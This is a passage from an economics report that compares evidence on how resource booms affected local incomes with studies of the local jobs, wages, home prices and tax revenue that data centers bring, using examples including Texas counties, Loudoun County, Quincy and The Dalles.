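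According to a USDA Economic Research Service summary of other researchers' figures, households in boom counties earned $5,000 a year more than similar households elsewhere from 1975 to 1979, and $6,900 a year more from 1980 to 1984. They then earned over $8,000 a year less from 1985 to 1992. In total, they gained $59,500 and then lost at least $64,000 relative to those households. Because the gains came first, a family that saved its extra income at 3 percent interest could still have come out ahead, but one that took on a mortgage sized to its boom wages would have been in serious trouble.

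Local manufacturing also seems to suffer in the bust rather than the boom. Allcott and Keniston, in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, combined data on oil and gas deposits with census records of individual American factories. Drilling booms raised wages, which should shrink factories if Dutch disease works locally, but manufacturing as a whole grew. Some factories supplied the drillers, and others sold to local customers who had more to spend. Factories that sold to distant markets did contract, but their productivity held up, so there was no sign of the lasting loss of know-how that makes Dutch disease dangerous. This fits the Appalachian results, where the coal boom had almost no effect on manufacturing jobs.

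Much of that protection came from backward linkages, since an oil field buys pipe, pumps and machinery that nearby factories can make. An industry that buys its main equipment from far away can't count on the same protection.

### How much of the money stayed

Fracking gave economists a newer and larger boom to study. Drillers bore down into a layer of shale, turn the drill sideways, and pump in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Production took off in the mid-2000s in counties, many of them rural, that happened to lie above suitable shale.

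*Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks* (Feyrer, Mansur and Sacerdote, 2017) found that each $1 million of new oil and gas raised wages in the producing county by $80,000 and royalties and business income by $132,000. The total was $212,000, or about 21 cents of each dollar. Within 100 miles, it was $543,000, or 54 cents. These figures are about the closest the literature comes to measuring the retention ratio R, though they are shares of the value of output rather than of value added, and they leave out taxes.

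So most of the gain went outside the county that had the wells, because workers commute, landowners live elsewhere, and suppliers cluster in the nearest sizeable town. In a 2015 working paper, whose figures they later revised, Feyrer and colleagues found that $39,000 of every $66,000 in extra county wages went to people in drilling and trucking, and the remaining $27,000 to people in other industries, such as finance, hospitality and local government.

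James and Smith (2020) challenged the size of these effects in a comment on *Geographic Dispersion of Economic Shocks*. They pointed out that producing counties tend to be next to each other, so a county's income may rise partly because of wells in neighboring counties. A method that ignores this overstates the effect of the county's own wells. James and Smith's alternative method gave smaller effects. Feyrer and colleagues replied that the alternative is probably the right approach for isolating the effect of a county's own production, but that adding similar controls to their original method barely changed the results. In their simulations, the alternative method also underestimated the effects when county populations varied as much as they do in reality.

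The exact share is still unsettled after the exchange, and a cautious county official would treat 21 cents as an upper limit. About a third of the wage gain had disappeared within two years, which fits an industry that needs far more people to drill a well than to run one.

### Whether residents came out ahead

Income figures leave out the trucks, the noise and the fear of bad water. In *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing*, Bartik, Currie and colleagues (2019) tried to combine the income gains and these harms in one estimate. They used a geological index from the consulting firm Rystad Energy that rates how promising the shale is, and compared the most promising counties with others above the same shale formation, before and after fracking arrived there.

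According to the 2017 version by Bartik and colleagues, the promising counties were producing about $400 million more oil and gas a year three years after fracking began. Total income rose 4.4 to 6.9 percent and employment 3.6 to 5.4 percent. Local government revenue rose 15.5 percent and spending 12.9 percent. Spending on public safety rose 20 percent, but spending on education and health didn't increase. Violent crime still seems to have risen, though the estimate is only marginally significant, and Feyrer and colleagues found no significant change in crime in their 2015 paper.

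Nobody can directly observe what residents would pay to avoid noise and traffic. Bartik and colleagues infer it from how many people move in. If wages rise in a county and housing costs rise by less, people should arrive until the advantage disappears. When fewer arrive than the wages would predict, something about the place must be putting them off. In symbols:

change in the value of amenities = s × (change in population) − (change in income − β × change in rents)

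Each change is a percentage. β is the weight of housing in a household's budget, and s measures how reluctant people are to move. With β at 0.65, s at 0.40, income up 6.0 percent, and population and rents each up 2.7 percent, the result is 1.1 − (6.0 − 1.8), or a loss worth about 3 percent of income. That is near the top of the reported range of $1,000 to $1,600 per household a year.

The extra income outweighed this loss. The published study estimates an average net gain of about $2,500 per household a year, or 4.9 percent of income, compared with $1,300 to $1,900 in the 2017 version. Across the ten shale regions, the gain ranged from roughly zero to more than $10,000.

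How gains and losses are spread within a county may matter more for politics than the average. Take an invented county of 100 households in which 20 own mineral rights and gain $20,000 each, while the other 80 lose $1,000 each to traffic and higher rents. The average gain is $3,200, but most households are worse off. Bartik and colleagues acknowledge in a 2018 presentation that fracking may not benefit most residents even where the average benefit is positive. Retired renters do especially badly because they pay higher rents without earning higher wages. In many places, homeowners may have sold or never owned the mineral rights under their homes, so they live with the drilling but receive no royalties.

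The method also assumes that people know how much pollution they live with. If families learn later that it is worse than they thought, the true gain was smaller than house prices implied. A county-wide average also can't show harm concentrated near the wells. Currie, Greenstone and Meckel found effects on infant health within two kilometers of a fracking site and none farther away. In Pennsylvania's Marcellus region, being near a site cut the price of homes that relied on well water by about 20 percent relative to homes with piped water.

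### Public money in Brazil

In the shale counties, most of the gain came from wages and royalties. In Brazil's coastal towns, nearly all the gain from offshore oil arrives through local government. The platforms are at sea and buy little from the nearest town, but the state-controlled oil company Petrobras pays royalties that reach the coastal municipalities. These towns are therefore a fair test of what public revenue can do on its own.

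*Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared municipalities with different amounts of oil. Offshore oil had no effect on the rest of the local economy, but it raised municipal revenue and the spending that officials reported on public goods and services. In household surveys and administrative records, however, social transfers, infrastructure, public services and household income rose by less than the reported spending implied, if at all.

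Some of the money was apparently stolen or wasted. In the 2009 version of the study, Caselli and Michaels used news coverage and federal police data and found more alleged illegal activity associated with mayors where oil output was very large. Allegations are weaker evidence than convictions, and a town that suddenly becomes rich may attract more reporters and police. The evidence of a gap between reported spending and actual services doesn't depend on these allegations, but waste could explain that gap as easily as theft.

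A data center resembles an offshore platform in that most of what the host community can hope to keep is tax revenue. Brazil's record is a reason not to count that revenue as a benefit before checking what it bought. But American counties have different auditors and courts, so the Brazilian result is weak evidence of how often they would repeat it.

### Purchasing and conflict in Peru

The Yanacocha gold mine, near the city of Cajamarca in northern Peru, provides the clearest evidence that a mine can help its neighbors by buying from them. In *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (2013), Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud used household surveys from 1997 to 2006, when the mine was expanding its local purchasing and hiring. They compared households near the city with households farther away and found that a 10 percent increase in the mine's activity was associated with a rise of about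 1.7 percent in real income in the mine's supply area. The effect faded with distance. They found no comparable effect on incomes from the tax money that the mine sent to local governments.

This is a single, very large mine, but other research on Peru has found similar results. A draft review from the Natural Resource Governance Institute cites several studies that found higher incomes in producing regions, and attributes the gains to hiring, local purchases and company contributions to development projects. *Poverty, Inequality, and the Local Natural Resource Curse* (Loayza, Mier y Teran and Rigolini, 2013) found better average living standards in mining districts than in otherwise similar ones, but also more inequality within districts and between mining districts and their neighbors. *Extractive industries and local development in the Peruvian highlands* (Ticci and Escobal, 2013) found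 that new mines drew migrants and had some positive effects.

Even so, Peru had many violent disputes over mining in these years. A natural remedy is to send more of the tax money back to the places that mining harms, and Peru did this on a large scale. A rule called the *canon minero* gives half of the income tax that mining companies pay to the regional and local governments of the areas that produce the minerals. When metal prices rose in the 2000s, some small mountain districts became rich very quickly.

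*Aggravating the Resource Curse* (Javier Arellano-Yanguas, 2011) found that regions receiving more of this money had more conflict, partly because the transfers gave people something new to fight over. Mayors and regional presidents competed for shares, villages near a mine demanded more from both the company and the municipality, and officials often couldn't spend the money fast enough to satisfy anyone. In June 2008, protesters in the Moquegua region blocked a main highway and held police officers captive because the formula gave the neighboring region of Tacna far more money, though the same company mined copper in both.

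The link between transfers and conflict doesn't prove that the transfers caused the conflict. A region receives more money when its mines produce more, but bigger mines also take more land and water, which people fight about whether or not the region gets any of the tax. The Moquegua dispute, however, was plainly about how to divide the revenue. Sharing revenue with a host region doesn't prevent conflict if people don't accept the rule for dividing it.

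### What separated the places that gained

The best evidence from a single site is for local purchasing. The Yanacocha result is also encouraging because a company can change its purchasing policy, unlike the location of a coal seam. But local purchasing depends on nearby firms being able to supply what the company needs. Firms in Cajamarca could sell the mine transport, food and building work, but firms in Antofagasta rarely won the specialist contracts.

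The evidence on how the length of a boom affects a place is mixed. Headwaters Economics, in *Prolonged oil and natural gas specialization leads to lower per capita income*, looked at counties in six western states from 1980 to 2011 and found that those that stayed specialized in oil and gas for longer had lower incomes, more crime and less education. But a 2011 study by Guy Michaels, cited by Feyrer and colleagues, found that oil-rich counties in the American South grew faster than others in both population and income per person between 1890 and 1990. The two results can both be right. A county with nothing else to offer stays specialized in oil, so long specialization may partly reflect a weak economy, which is also the problem with the Sachs and Warner measure. Southern oil counties had a century in which other businesses could grow up around the oil. Short booms seem to do the most harm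 when residents make commitments as if the boom were permanent, as they did in the West around 1980.

Institutions are the condition people cite most often to explain whether extraction benefits a place, but local studies have tested it less than other conditions. Brazil's municipalities all operate under the same national law, so comparing them cannot show what oil money would have done under a better one. The evidence that institutions decide the outcome still comes mainly from comparing countries, and it has the weaknesses of that method. The local studies do show that revenue alone does not reliably benefit host communities. It bought little in coastal Brazil and had no measurable effect on household income around Yanacocha.

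Ownership may be the largest difference between the American results and the others. In the United States a private landowner can own the oil and gas underground and collect a royalty, typically 12 to 20 percent of the value of production, whereas in Peru and Brazil the state owns underground resources. Royalties and business income made up more than 60 percent of what the shale counties kept. Without that income, a county would have kept 8 cents on the dollar instead of 21, with the same truck traffic and noise. A data center pays no royalty, so comparing it with fracking overstates its local benefits unless wages, purchases or taxes are large enough to fill the gap.

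## How many local jobs do data centers create?

Wages are one of the few things that could make up for the missing royalties, and developers usually lead their announcements with job totals. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, notes that these totals often combine temporary construction jobs with permanent ones, and that some sites with thousands of builders later employ fewer than a tenth as many people.

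A data center also affects jobs at other local employers. It can bring work to electricians and restaurants, but it can also hire people away from employers who then fail to replace them. Economists therefore want the net figure, meaning how many more jobs the county has than it would have had without the data center. Recent estimates range from about zero to several thousand jobs per county.

### Gross jobs and net jobs

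Many of the large figures come from input-output models, which are tables showing how much each industry buys from every other. An economist enters a project's planned spending, and the model calculates the extra sales at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their pay. It then converts those sales into jobs using a fixed ratio of jobs to sales.

Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this method counts gross jobs. It assumes that a region has an unlimited supply of workers, so every opening at a data center becomes a new job for the region. In a made-up example, a data center hires 50 technicians, and local hospitals and phone companies lose 30 jobs because they can't replace workers who left for the data center. The gross gain is 50 jobs and the net gain is 20.

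Careful input-output studies can produce modest job estimates. Eric Thompson's 2019 study of Sarpy County, Nebraska, which Hicks praises, put one data center's effect at 154 jobs a year during construction and 37 during operation. Industry forecasts run much higher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) forecasts 5,200 jobs a year during two years of construction, and then 740 a year across the state, for a 50-megawatt facility. The Chamber used REMI PI+, a fuller economic model than a plain input-output table, but nobody has checked its forecast against the results of past projects.

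*This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) reports on an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 American data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023. The researchers found about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt after three to five years, or about 137 jobs for a 50-megawatt site. This is a rough check on the Chamber's figure of 740, which is higher partly because the Chamber counted jobs across a whole state. But the researchers also found little effect on shops and restaurants, where forecasters expect workers' spending to create jobs.

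### Counties that were already growing

To measure a data center's net effect on jobs, economists have to estimate what would have happened in the host county without it, using other counties for comparison. The main difficulty is that companies look for power, fiber and land, and counties that have all three tend to be doing well already. Bahar and Wright found that private employment in future host counties grew 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8 percent in other counties. When they compared hosts with non-hosts before and after opening without accounting for this earlier growth, data centers appeared to raise employment by 15 percent. When they accounted for it, the estimate fell to 4.2 percent.

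Economists usually start with a method called difference-in-differences. If employment in host counties grows 10 percent after a data center opens and employment elsewhere grows 4 percent over the same years, the estimated effect is the difference, 6 percentage points. This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the data center, which is called the parallel trends assumption. As with the Appalachian coal counties, economists check this assumption by comparing the two groups' growth in earlier years.

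Hicks applied the method to all 254 counties in Texas, using the state's registry of data centers that receive tax breaks and quarterly employment records from 2000 to 2024. Employment in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, didn't rise. The estimated gain in data processing alone was 153 jobs per data center, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The one clear gain was about 195 jobs per data center in the construction of non-residential buildings. For construction as a whole, the parallel trends test failed, and a second method, which followed employment for two years before and after each opening, found no clear gain.

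The second method showed a lasting jump in jobs in one narrow category, computing infrastructure, although the wider information sector stayed flat. Hicks suspects that some of the jump is reclassification. Since 2010, telecommunications carriers nationwide have lost 294,000 jobs while data processing has gained 256,000, and some of these may be the same people doing similar work under a new industry code.

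The Texas results rule out a large boom but are compatible with a small gain, so Hicks's conclusion that the net effect is zero is too strong. Employment in a county with 100,000 jobs can easily change by 1 percent, or 1,000 jobs, in a year for unrelated reasons, which would make a gain of 150 jobs hard to detect.

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets: Evidence from the Texas Experience* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports much the same result. Construction employment rose briefly. Employment in information and professional services also rose briefly before the data centers began operating, but showed no significant growth after that. Neither large nor small facilities attracted a cluster of technology employers, probably because AI can be trained far from the people who use it.

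Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties across the country before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose 0.9 percent in the first three years and about 3.5 percent in the longer term. The number of business establishments rose 4.7 percent in the longer term, and building permits rose 16.1 percent. Employment rose 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties, but the spillovers to jobs and wages were negligible in less populous counties.

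The metropolitan figure is hard to attribute to a data center alone. In a county with 100,000 jobs, 4.1 percent is 4,100 jobs, and a large campus might employ 200 people. Bahar and Wright cite benchmark estimates by the economist Enrico Moretti and a co-author, in which each new job in an industry that sells outside the region leads to about 1.6 further local jobs, or 2.5 in high technology. Even at 2.5, a campus with 200 staff accounts for 700 jobs in total. Later data centers, years of construction, or public hiring paid for by new tax revenue could explain some of the remainder. Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years of the first. But some of the remainder is probably growth that these counties would have had anyway. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that companies choose sites partly for expected growth, so researchers cannot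 treat a data center's opening as an independent cause.

### Fiber routes and foreign demand

Alvarez and colleagues looked instead for something that steered data centers toward some counties and had no other influence on jobs there. Economists call this an instrument. Theirs was a shift-share instrument, which multiplies two numbers for each county. The share measures how exposed the county was to data center growth before that growth began. The shift measures how fast the industry grew somewhere else, where conditions in the county could not have been the cause. The first version of the study, in May 2026, used two such products:

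- closeness to the nearest long-distance fiber node × growth of data center revenue in China
- the county's share of the nation's urban college-educated population in 1980 × growth of data center revenue in the rest of the world, leaving out China and the United States

The calculation first uses these products to predict how much data center revenue each county gained after 1995, then tests whether counties with more predicted revenue growth also gained more jobs. If predicted growth is one unit higher in one county than in another, and employment in the first grew 4 percent more, the estimated effect is 4 percent per unit. One unit is a step on a logarithmic scale, roughly a 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue.

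Alvarez and colleagues compared about 3,100 counties in 1995 with the same counties in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. By 2020, each unit had raised total employment by 3.9 percent and data-processing employment by about 29 percent. Excluding data-processing jobs, the increase in total employment was still 3.8 percent, because that industry makes up less than 1 percent of county employment. The effect on construction jobs was more than eight times larger by 2005 than by 2020, which fits a building boom that fades.

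The total is uncertain because the estimated employment effect changes with the method. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used a yes-or-no measure of whether a county had ever hosted a data center, employment appeared to rise by more than 17 percent, far more than even several facilities could plausibly create.

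The instrument probably explains this. Within any one comparison, such as 1995 to 2020, the growth of Chinese revenue is the same number for every county, so all the variation between counties comes from the shares. Of the two shares, the 1980 college population had by far the stronger statistical link to data center growth. Places with many educated city dwellers in 1980 had plenty of reasons besides data centers to prosper after 1995.

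Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both shares. The new ones are based on where the terrain made long fiber routes cheap to build, often along existing railroad lines, and where a data center can physically connect to those routes. The new instrument multiplies these shares by the growth of large facilities outside the United States. It is more credible because it does not systematically predict how counties performed before the modern expansion of data centers. The new estimates still show gains in total employment, establishments, payroll and construction, with the construction gains again strongest over short periods.

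The MIT researchers found that many of the jobs that followed data centers were in transportation and warehousing, although a data center needs little of either once it is running. The data centers may not have caused these jobs, because flat land beside a railroad also suits warehouses, which spread quickly in the same decades.

### How 4,400 jobs became 100 to 200

Bahar and Wright's study changed more than any other, and the change shows how much the comparison group matters. Their May 5, 2026 paper covered 93 counties that got their first large data center (over 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024. It used the synthetic control method, which compares each host county with a weighted average of counties that never hosted a large data center. For example, if an average weighted 60 percent to one county and 40 percent to another closely tracked the host's employment before the data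 center opened, any gap afterward is the estimated effect.

After six years, the hosts were 4 to 5 percent ahead of their twins in total private employment. In the median host county this meant about 4,400 jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector. Bahar and Wright also calculated a local multiplier for the median hyperscale county, which had about four large facilities:

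multiplier = (total new jobs − jobs at the data centers) / jobs at the data centers = (1,637 − 500) / 500 ≈ 2.3

Bahar and Wright reached the figure of 500 by assuming 125 workers at each facility. With 200 workers each, the multiplier falls to about 1, and with 75 it rises to about 4.5, so the estimate depends mostly on a staffing figure they had to assume.

Several results in the paper suggested that 4,400 was too high. First, the twin counties weren't similar enough to the hosts. Between 2003 and 2007 the twins grew 10.3 percent on average and the hosts 13.6 percent, a difference nearly as large as the effect the paper reported. Second, the employment gain was about the same, 4 to 5 percent, whether a county had one large data center, two or three, or more. Bahar and Wright took this to mean that the first data center produces most of the gain. But the gain would also look the same if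 it came from the kind of county that attracts data centers, however many it ended up with.

A third reason for caution is a test in which Bahar and Wright gave 300 counties without data centers an invented opening date and ran the same analysis on them. After six years, 63 percent of these counties showed a gap in total employment at least as large as the average for counties with real openings. The test was harsh because it compared an average of many counties with single counties, which vary more, and Bahar and Wright judged it inconclusive. They also tried an instrument based on how many high-voltage substations a county already had, but did not rely on it because it also predicted growth in finance and manufacturing, which have no obvious link to data centers.

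Later in 2026, the researchers enlarged their sample to about 1,500 facilities and changed the comparison group. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, their summary of the revised results, compares places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. The 52 canceled projects were in counties that had passed the same search for power, land and fiber, so these counties resemble hosts in ways that a blend of ordinary counties may not.

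In the revised results, employment in data processing rises by 56 percent over the first decade and employment in telecommunications by 43 percent. Both sectors start small, so these increases amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county, depending on the type of facility.

The fall from 4,400 to 100–200 somewhat overstates the correction, because the first number counted all private jobs and the second is derived from gains in particular industries. The conclusion still changed, because a gain of 100 to 200 jobs is roughly the on-site staff of one hyperscale campus, which leaves little room for a multiplier of 2.3. The gain is also close to Hicks's uncertain estimate of 153 data-processing jobs in Texas.

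Counties where projects were canceled are also an imperfect comparison, because some reasons for canceling also affect jobs. If a project fails because the local grid has no spare capacity, other employers in that county may also struggle to expand, and the comparison may overstate the jobs that data centers create. If it fails because residents of a thriving suburb organized against it, the comparison may understate those jobs. With only 52 cases, a few unusual counties could change the result.

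The older figure of 4 to 5 percent still appears in an excerpt by Bahar and Wright in the trade magazine Site Selection. A county official who reads it there would not learn that Bahar and Wright have since replaced it.

### City or countryside, hyperscale or colocation

Yue and Zeng's results fit the enclave view's prediction that metropolitan counties gain more than rural ones. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, which describes their research, also attributes this to rural counties lacking the needed contractors and suppliers. Rural facilities often have fewer than 100 permanent workers. But Yue and Zeng found a small fall in unemployment in non-metropolitan counties, so some residents there seem to benefit.

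Bahar and Wright's May paper found the opposite pattern, with a gain of 5.6 percent in the less populous half of their host counties and 3.3 percent in the more populous half. Their revision weakens the case for relying on either number. The groups also differ because Bahar and Wright count the less populous half of their hosts as rural, even if some contain a fair-sized city, whereas Yue and Zeng separated metropolitan counties from the rest.

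Percentages can also mislead here. If every data center brought 150 jobs, employment would rise 1.5 percent in a county with 10,000 jobs but only 0.04 percent in the median colocation county, which has 366,000. A single facility should therefore have a larger percentage effect in rural areas. Yue and Zeng found the reverse, so either cities multiply the initial jobs many times over, or their method still picks up growth that would have happened anyway, or both.

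In the revised results, both hyperscale campuses and colocation facilities raise employment in data processing, but only hyperscale campuses raise it in telecommunications. This is evidence against another prediction of the enclave view, that hyperscale campuses bring smaller gains than colocation facilities. Bahar and Wright attribute the difference to the high-capacity fiber and network operations centers that a hyperscale campus needs. A colocation facility's tenants may have no staff in the area.

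The direction of this difference is more certain than its size, and the explanation has changed twice. In the first May paper, information-sector employment rose 43 percent in hyperscale counties and fell 5 percent in colocation counties. Bahar and Wright credited local suppliers such as fiber contractors. The 43 percent increase amounted to only about 290 jobs because the median hyperscale county started with a small information sector.

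In *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, Bahar and Wright (2026) later broke that sector into its parts and found that suppliers explained little of the difference. Telecommunications grew by 46 percent in counties with hyperscale campuses and by 36 percent in counties with colocation facilities. Most of the difference came from a category that covered internet publishing and search companies. They concluded that internet firms were moving closer to the computers they use.

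That conclusion is less reliable because government statisticians reorganized the industry codes for internet companies during the study period. Job postings closer to the sites gave it some support. After a hyperscale campus opened, postings by other data center and cloud firms within five kilometers nearly tripled relative to postings 25 to 50 kilometers away, though this result came from only 17 sites. Postings by software publishers and technology consultants didn't rise. There is little evidence that a county can attract a cluster of software companies by hosting a data center.

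### Wages and home prices

A county that adds few jobs can still gain, for instance if employers have to raise wages to keep their staff. The studies seem to disagree about this too. Yue and Zeng found that wages rose 5 percent in the longer term. Bahar and Wright reported in their May paper that average wages rose about 3 percent, for both existing workers and new hires, but found no change in their revision.

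Alvarez and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that wages rose 5.9 percent per unit of data center growth by 2020. Their figure, taken from tax records, is the total of all wages reported in a county, so it rises when more people work there. The number of tax returns also rose 5.9 percent, so wages per return were flat, which agrees with the revised Bahar and Wright result. Total income per return rose about 2 percent, presumably from sources such as business profits, investments or property.

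Home prices rose in every study that measured them, though the increase was not always statistically significant. Bahar and Wright first estimated a 2 percent rise that they could not distinguish from zero, and their revised estimates range from 2 to 5 percent. Alvarez and colleagues found increases over every period they examined, and those held up when they compared counties within the same state. Their first version estimated an increase of 17.7 percentage points per unit by 2020, some of which probably reflects the general appeal of the educated cities that the first instrument favored.

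When home prices rise and wages stay flat, homeowners benefit and renters are worse off. If rents rise with prices, a household that pays $12,000 a year in rent would pay $240 to $600 more after a 2 to 5 percent increase, with no increase in wages to cover it. Retired renters in fracking counties faced the same problem, but working renters there earned higher wages.

### Why the estimates differ

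| Study | Period | Compared with | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 2000–2024, Texas only | Texas counties without a new data center | No net gain in the information sector; about 195 jobs in non-residential building |
| Yue and Zeng | First three years after opening, then longer | Similar counties without a data center | Up 0.9%, later about 3.5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | 1995 to 2020 | Counties with less predicted data center growth | Up 3.9% per unit of revenue growth |
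| Bahar and Wright, May version | 2003–2024, six years after opening | Blends of counties that never hosted | Up 4–5%, or about 4,400 jobs |
| Brookings, revised version | 2003–2024, first decade | Places with canceled projects | About 100–200 jobs |

Timing explains some of the disagreement. Hicks's quarter-by-quarter analysis stops two years after each opening, so it could have missed a gradual effect like the one Yue and Zeng found, in which gains were small for three years and grew later. Alvarez and colleagues' analysis starts in 1995, when companies were building the first generation of internet facilities near big cities, so their estimates partly reflect that period.

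The studies also measure different outcomes. Hicks measured jobs in separate industries, and could not use the main method for total employment because host counties were already on a different trend. Yue and Zeng and the first Bahar and Wright paper measured employment across the whole county. A study of one industry can miss new jobs in others, such as restaurants, while total employment also reflects unrelated changes in a growing county. Neither approach shows whether residents got the jobs, because workplace records don't distinguish them from commuters.

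The choice of comparison group seems to matter most. The estimates fall as the comparison gets closer to places a data center company would have chosen, from 15 percent in Bahar and Wright's simple comparison to 4 percent with blended twins and at most a few hundred jobs with canceled projects. The exception is the new version of the Alvarez study, which has a stronger design than the first and still finds gains in total employment. For a single facility in a small county, the best current guess is a gain close to the number of people who work there, plus a construction boom that ends when the facility is finished. The gain may be bigger in a large metropolitan county that keeps adding facilities, but nobody has convincingly separated it from growth that was already under way.

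### Campuses larger than any in the data

These estimates all come mostly from data centers much smaller than the ones companies now propose. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most facilities built in the past draw one or two megawatts or less, and that most existing ones draw less than 100. New requests for grid connections generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000. The studies' employment records end between 2020 and 2024, before most of the AI building boom.

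Scaling up the old results to a one-gigawatt campus gives a total that conflicts with reported staffing levels. At the MIT rate of 2.74 jobs per megawatt, the campus would bring 2,740 local jobs. At the staffing levels Latitude Media reports for the most automated campuses, it would have 250 to 400 operators. Each operator would have to support about six to ten other jobs to reach 2,740, which is far above the benchmark multipliers. Jobs per megawatt probably fall as campuses grow, because a security gate needs the same number of guards whether the campus uses 50 megawatts or 500.

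Larger, longer construction projects could create more jobs for local people. A 12-month project with 1,500 workers ends before many local businesses can respond, but a campus that employs 3,000 people and keeps adding phases for a decade might give a local electrical contractor time to train apprentices and buy equipment. Some of the new campuses also have their own gas-fired power plants, which need staff. But when a project needs more workers than a small county can supply, more of them come from elsewhere, as happened on the Trans-Alaska Pipeline.

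Bahar and Wright left Northern Virginia and other early clusters out of their May sample because those places had advantages that no comparison county could match. Their results therefore describe counties that are new to the industry and can't show whether a rural county that keeps adding campuses for twenty years would develop the contractors and specialists that Northern Virginia has.

Six years of employment data, the span Bahar and Wright used in May, won't exist for the Abilene campus until the early 2030s.

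## Do the taxes outweigh the local costs?

Data centers employ few people on site, so a host community gains mainly from the taxes they pay. They also need little from local government. Officials in the Virginia counties with the most data centers told JLARC that industries with more workers put more demand on roads and schools. The case for hosting a campus therefore depends on whether its taxes make up for its effects on power bills, water, air and noise.

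### Twenty years of tax on a $1 billion campus

Land and buildings hold their value far better than servers do, so the two kinds of property need separate treatment. This example uses invented round numbers, though the five-year replacement cycle and the large share of equipment come close to what JLARC found in Virginia. It makes these assumptions:

- The campus costs $1 billion, made up of $300 million for land and buildings and $700 million for equipment.
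- All the local taxing bodies together charge 1 percent a year on the taxable value of both.
- Land and buildings stay at $300 million for 20 years.
- Assessors value equipment at full cost in its first year, then at 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of cost.
- The company replaces all the equipment every five years at the same price.
- Tax rates don't change, and the totals ignore inflation and interest.

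In the first year, the equipment brings in $7 million in taxes and the land and buildings $3 million. By the fifth year, the equipment brings in only $1.4 million, and then the cycle starts again. Suppose the county grants an 85 percent abatement on all the property for the full 20 years.

| $ million | Full tax | After 85% abatement |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Year 5 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Average year | 7.2 | 1.1 |
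| 20-year total | 144 | 21.6 |
| 20-year total if the company never replaces the equipment | 81 | 12 |

In a county of 20,000 people, the full tax comes to $360 per person each year and the abated tax to $54. The bottom row matters because the county has no control over when a company buys new servers.

The tax rate on equipment matters even more. JLARC calculated that a data center with $150 million of equipment would pay between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years, depending on the Virginia locality. The example county would collect $4.5 million before its abatement. If these figures are scaled to $700 million of equipment over 20 years, the highest-tax locality would collect about $202 million from equipment and the lowest about $7.5 million. The example county would still collect $12.6 million after its 85 percent abatement. A county with a very low ordinary rate can therefore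 give up more revenue than one with a large abatement, and residents are less likely to notice.

Some counties have raised the rate after the industry was established. Prince William County (2025), also in Virginia, raised its equipment tax by 72 percent in a single year, from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of assessed value. It still expected the tax to remain its largest source of data center revenue, partly because it forecast more investment. But Prince William adjoins the largest data center market in the world, and the same increase might deter data centers from a remote county.

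### Loudoun, Quincy, The Dalles and Abilene

Loudoun County shows how much tax revenue data centers can bring a host community. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) puts the expected revenue at $1.3 billion this year, or about $3,000 per resident. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025) reports that data centers supply 38 percent of the county's general fund from less than 3 percent of its land. Homes made up 81 percent of the tax base in 2007 and about half in 2024.

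Buddy Rizer, who runs Loudoun County's economic development office, calculates that data centers save the average homeowner $3,531 a year, because the tax rate fell from $1.285 to $0.805 per $100 of assessed value between fiscal years 2012 and 2026. His estimate is probably too high because it applies the old rate to today's home values. When values rise, a county can cut its rate and still collect the same amount from each house. The local newspaper Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's bill would rise by about $141 in 2026 even though the rate stayed the same. The real saving is still likely to be large, but it depends on what Loudoun would have spent without data centers, which nobody can observe.

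Loudoun's problem is that it depends on taxes from data centers. *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a summary by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, shows that data centers supply 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of the increase in those taxes. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that the county has needed to keep approving new data centers, which residents increasingly oppose, to make up for falling tax revenue from old ones. The county has set up a stabilization fund and now plans to pay for $1.25 billion of its six-year building program from taxes, up from $903 million in an earlier plan. Spending uncertain revenue on buildings is safer than spending it on salaries, but the budget also added 234 staff positions.

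Quincy, Washington, is a farm town of about 7,500 people with about 30 data centers. Their property taxes continue to fund public construction, according to Route Fifty's *Big Tech wants to build a data center in your city*. The taxes also helped fund a new high school, according to *Case Studies*, which the small Kansas town of Linn Valley compiled while drafting its own data center rules. By 2022, however, data centers were using about 40 percent of the county's electricity, which pushed the county from hydropower toward gas.

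The Dalles, Oregon, turned to Google after losing its aluminum plant. The same compilation lists Google's property tax at roughly $5.4 million a year, with a 92 percent abatement and about 200 jobs. If the $5.4 million is the 8 percent that remains, the full tax would be about $67 million a year, in a town of 16,000. The town could not have counted on the full amount, because Google might have built less or gone elsewhere without the abatement.

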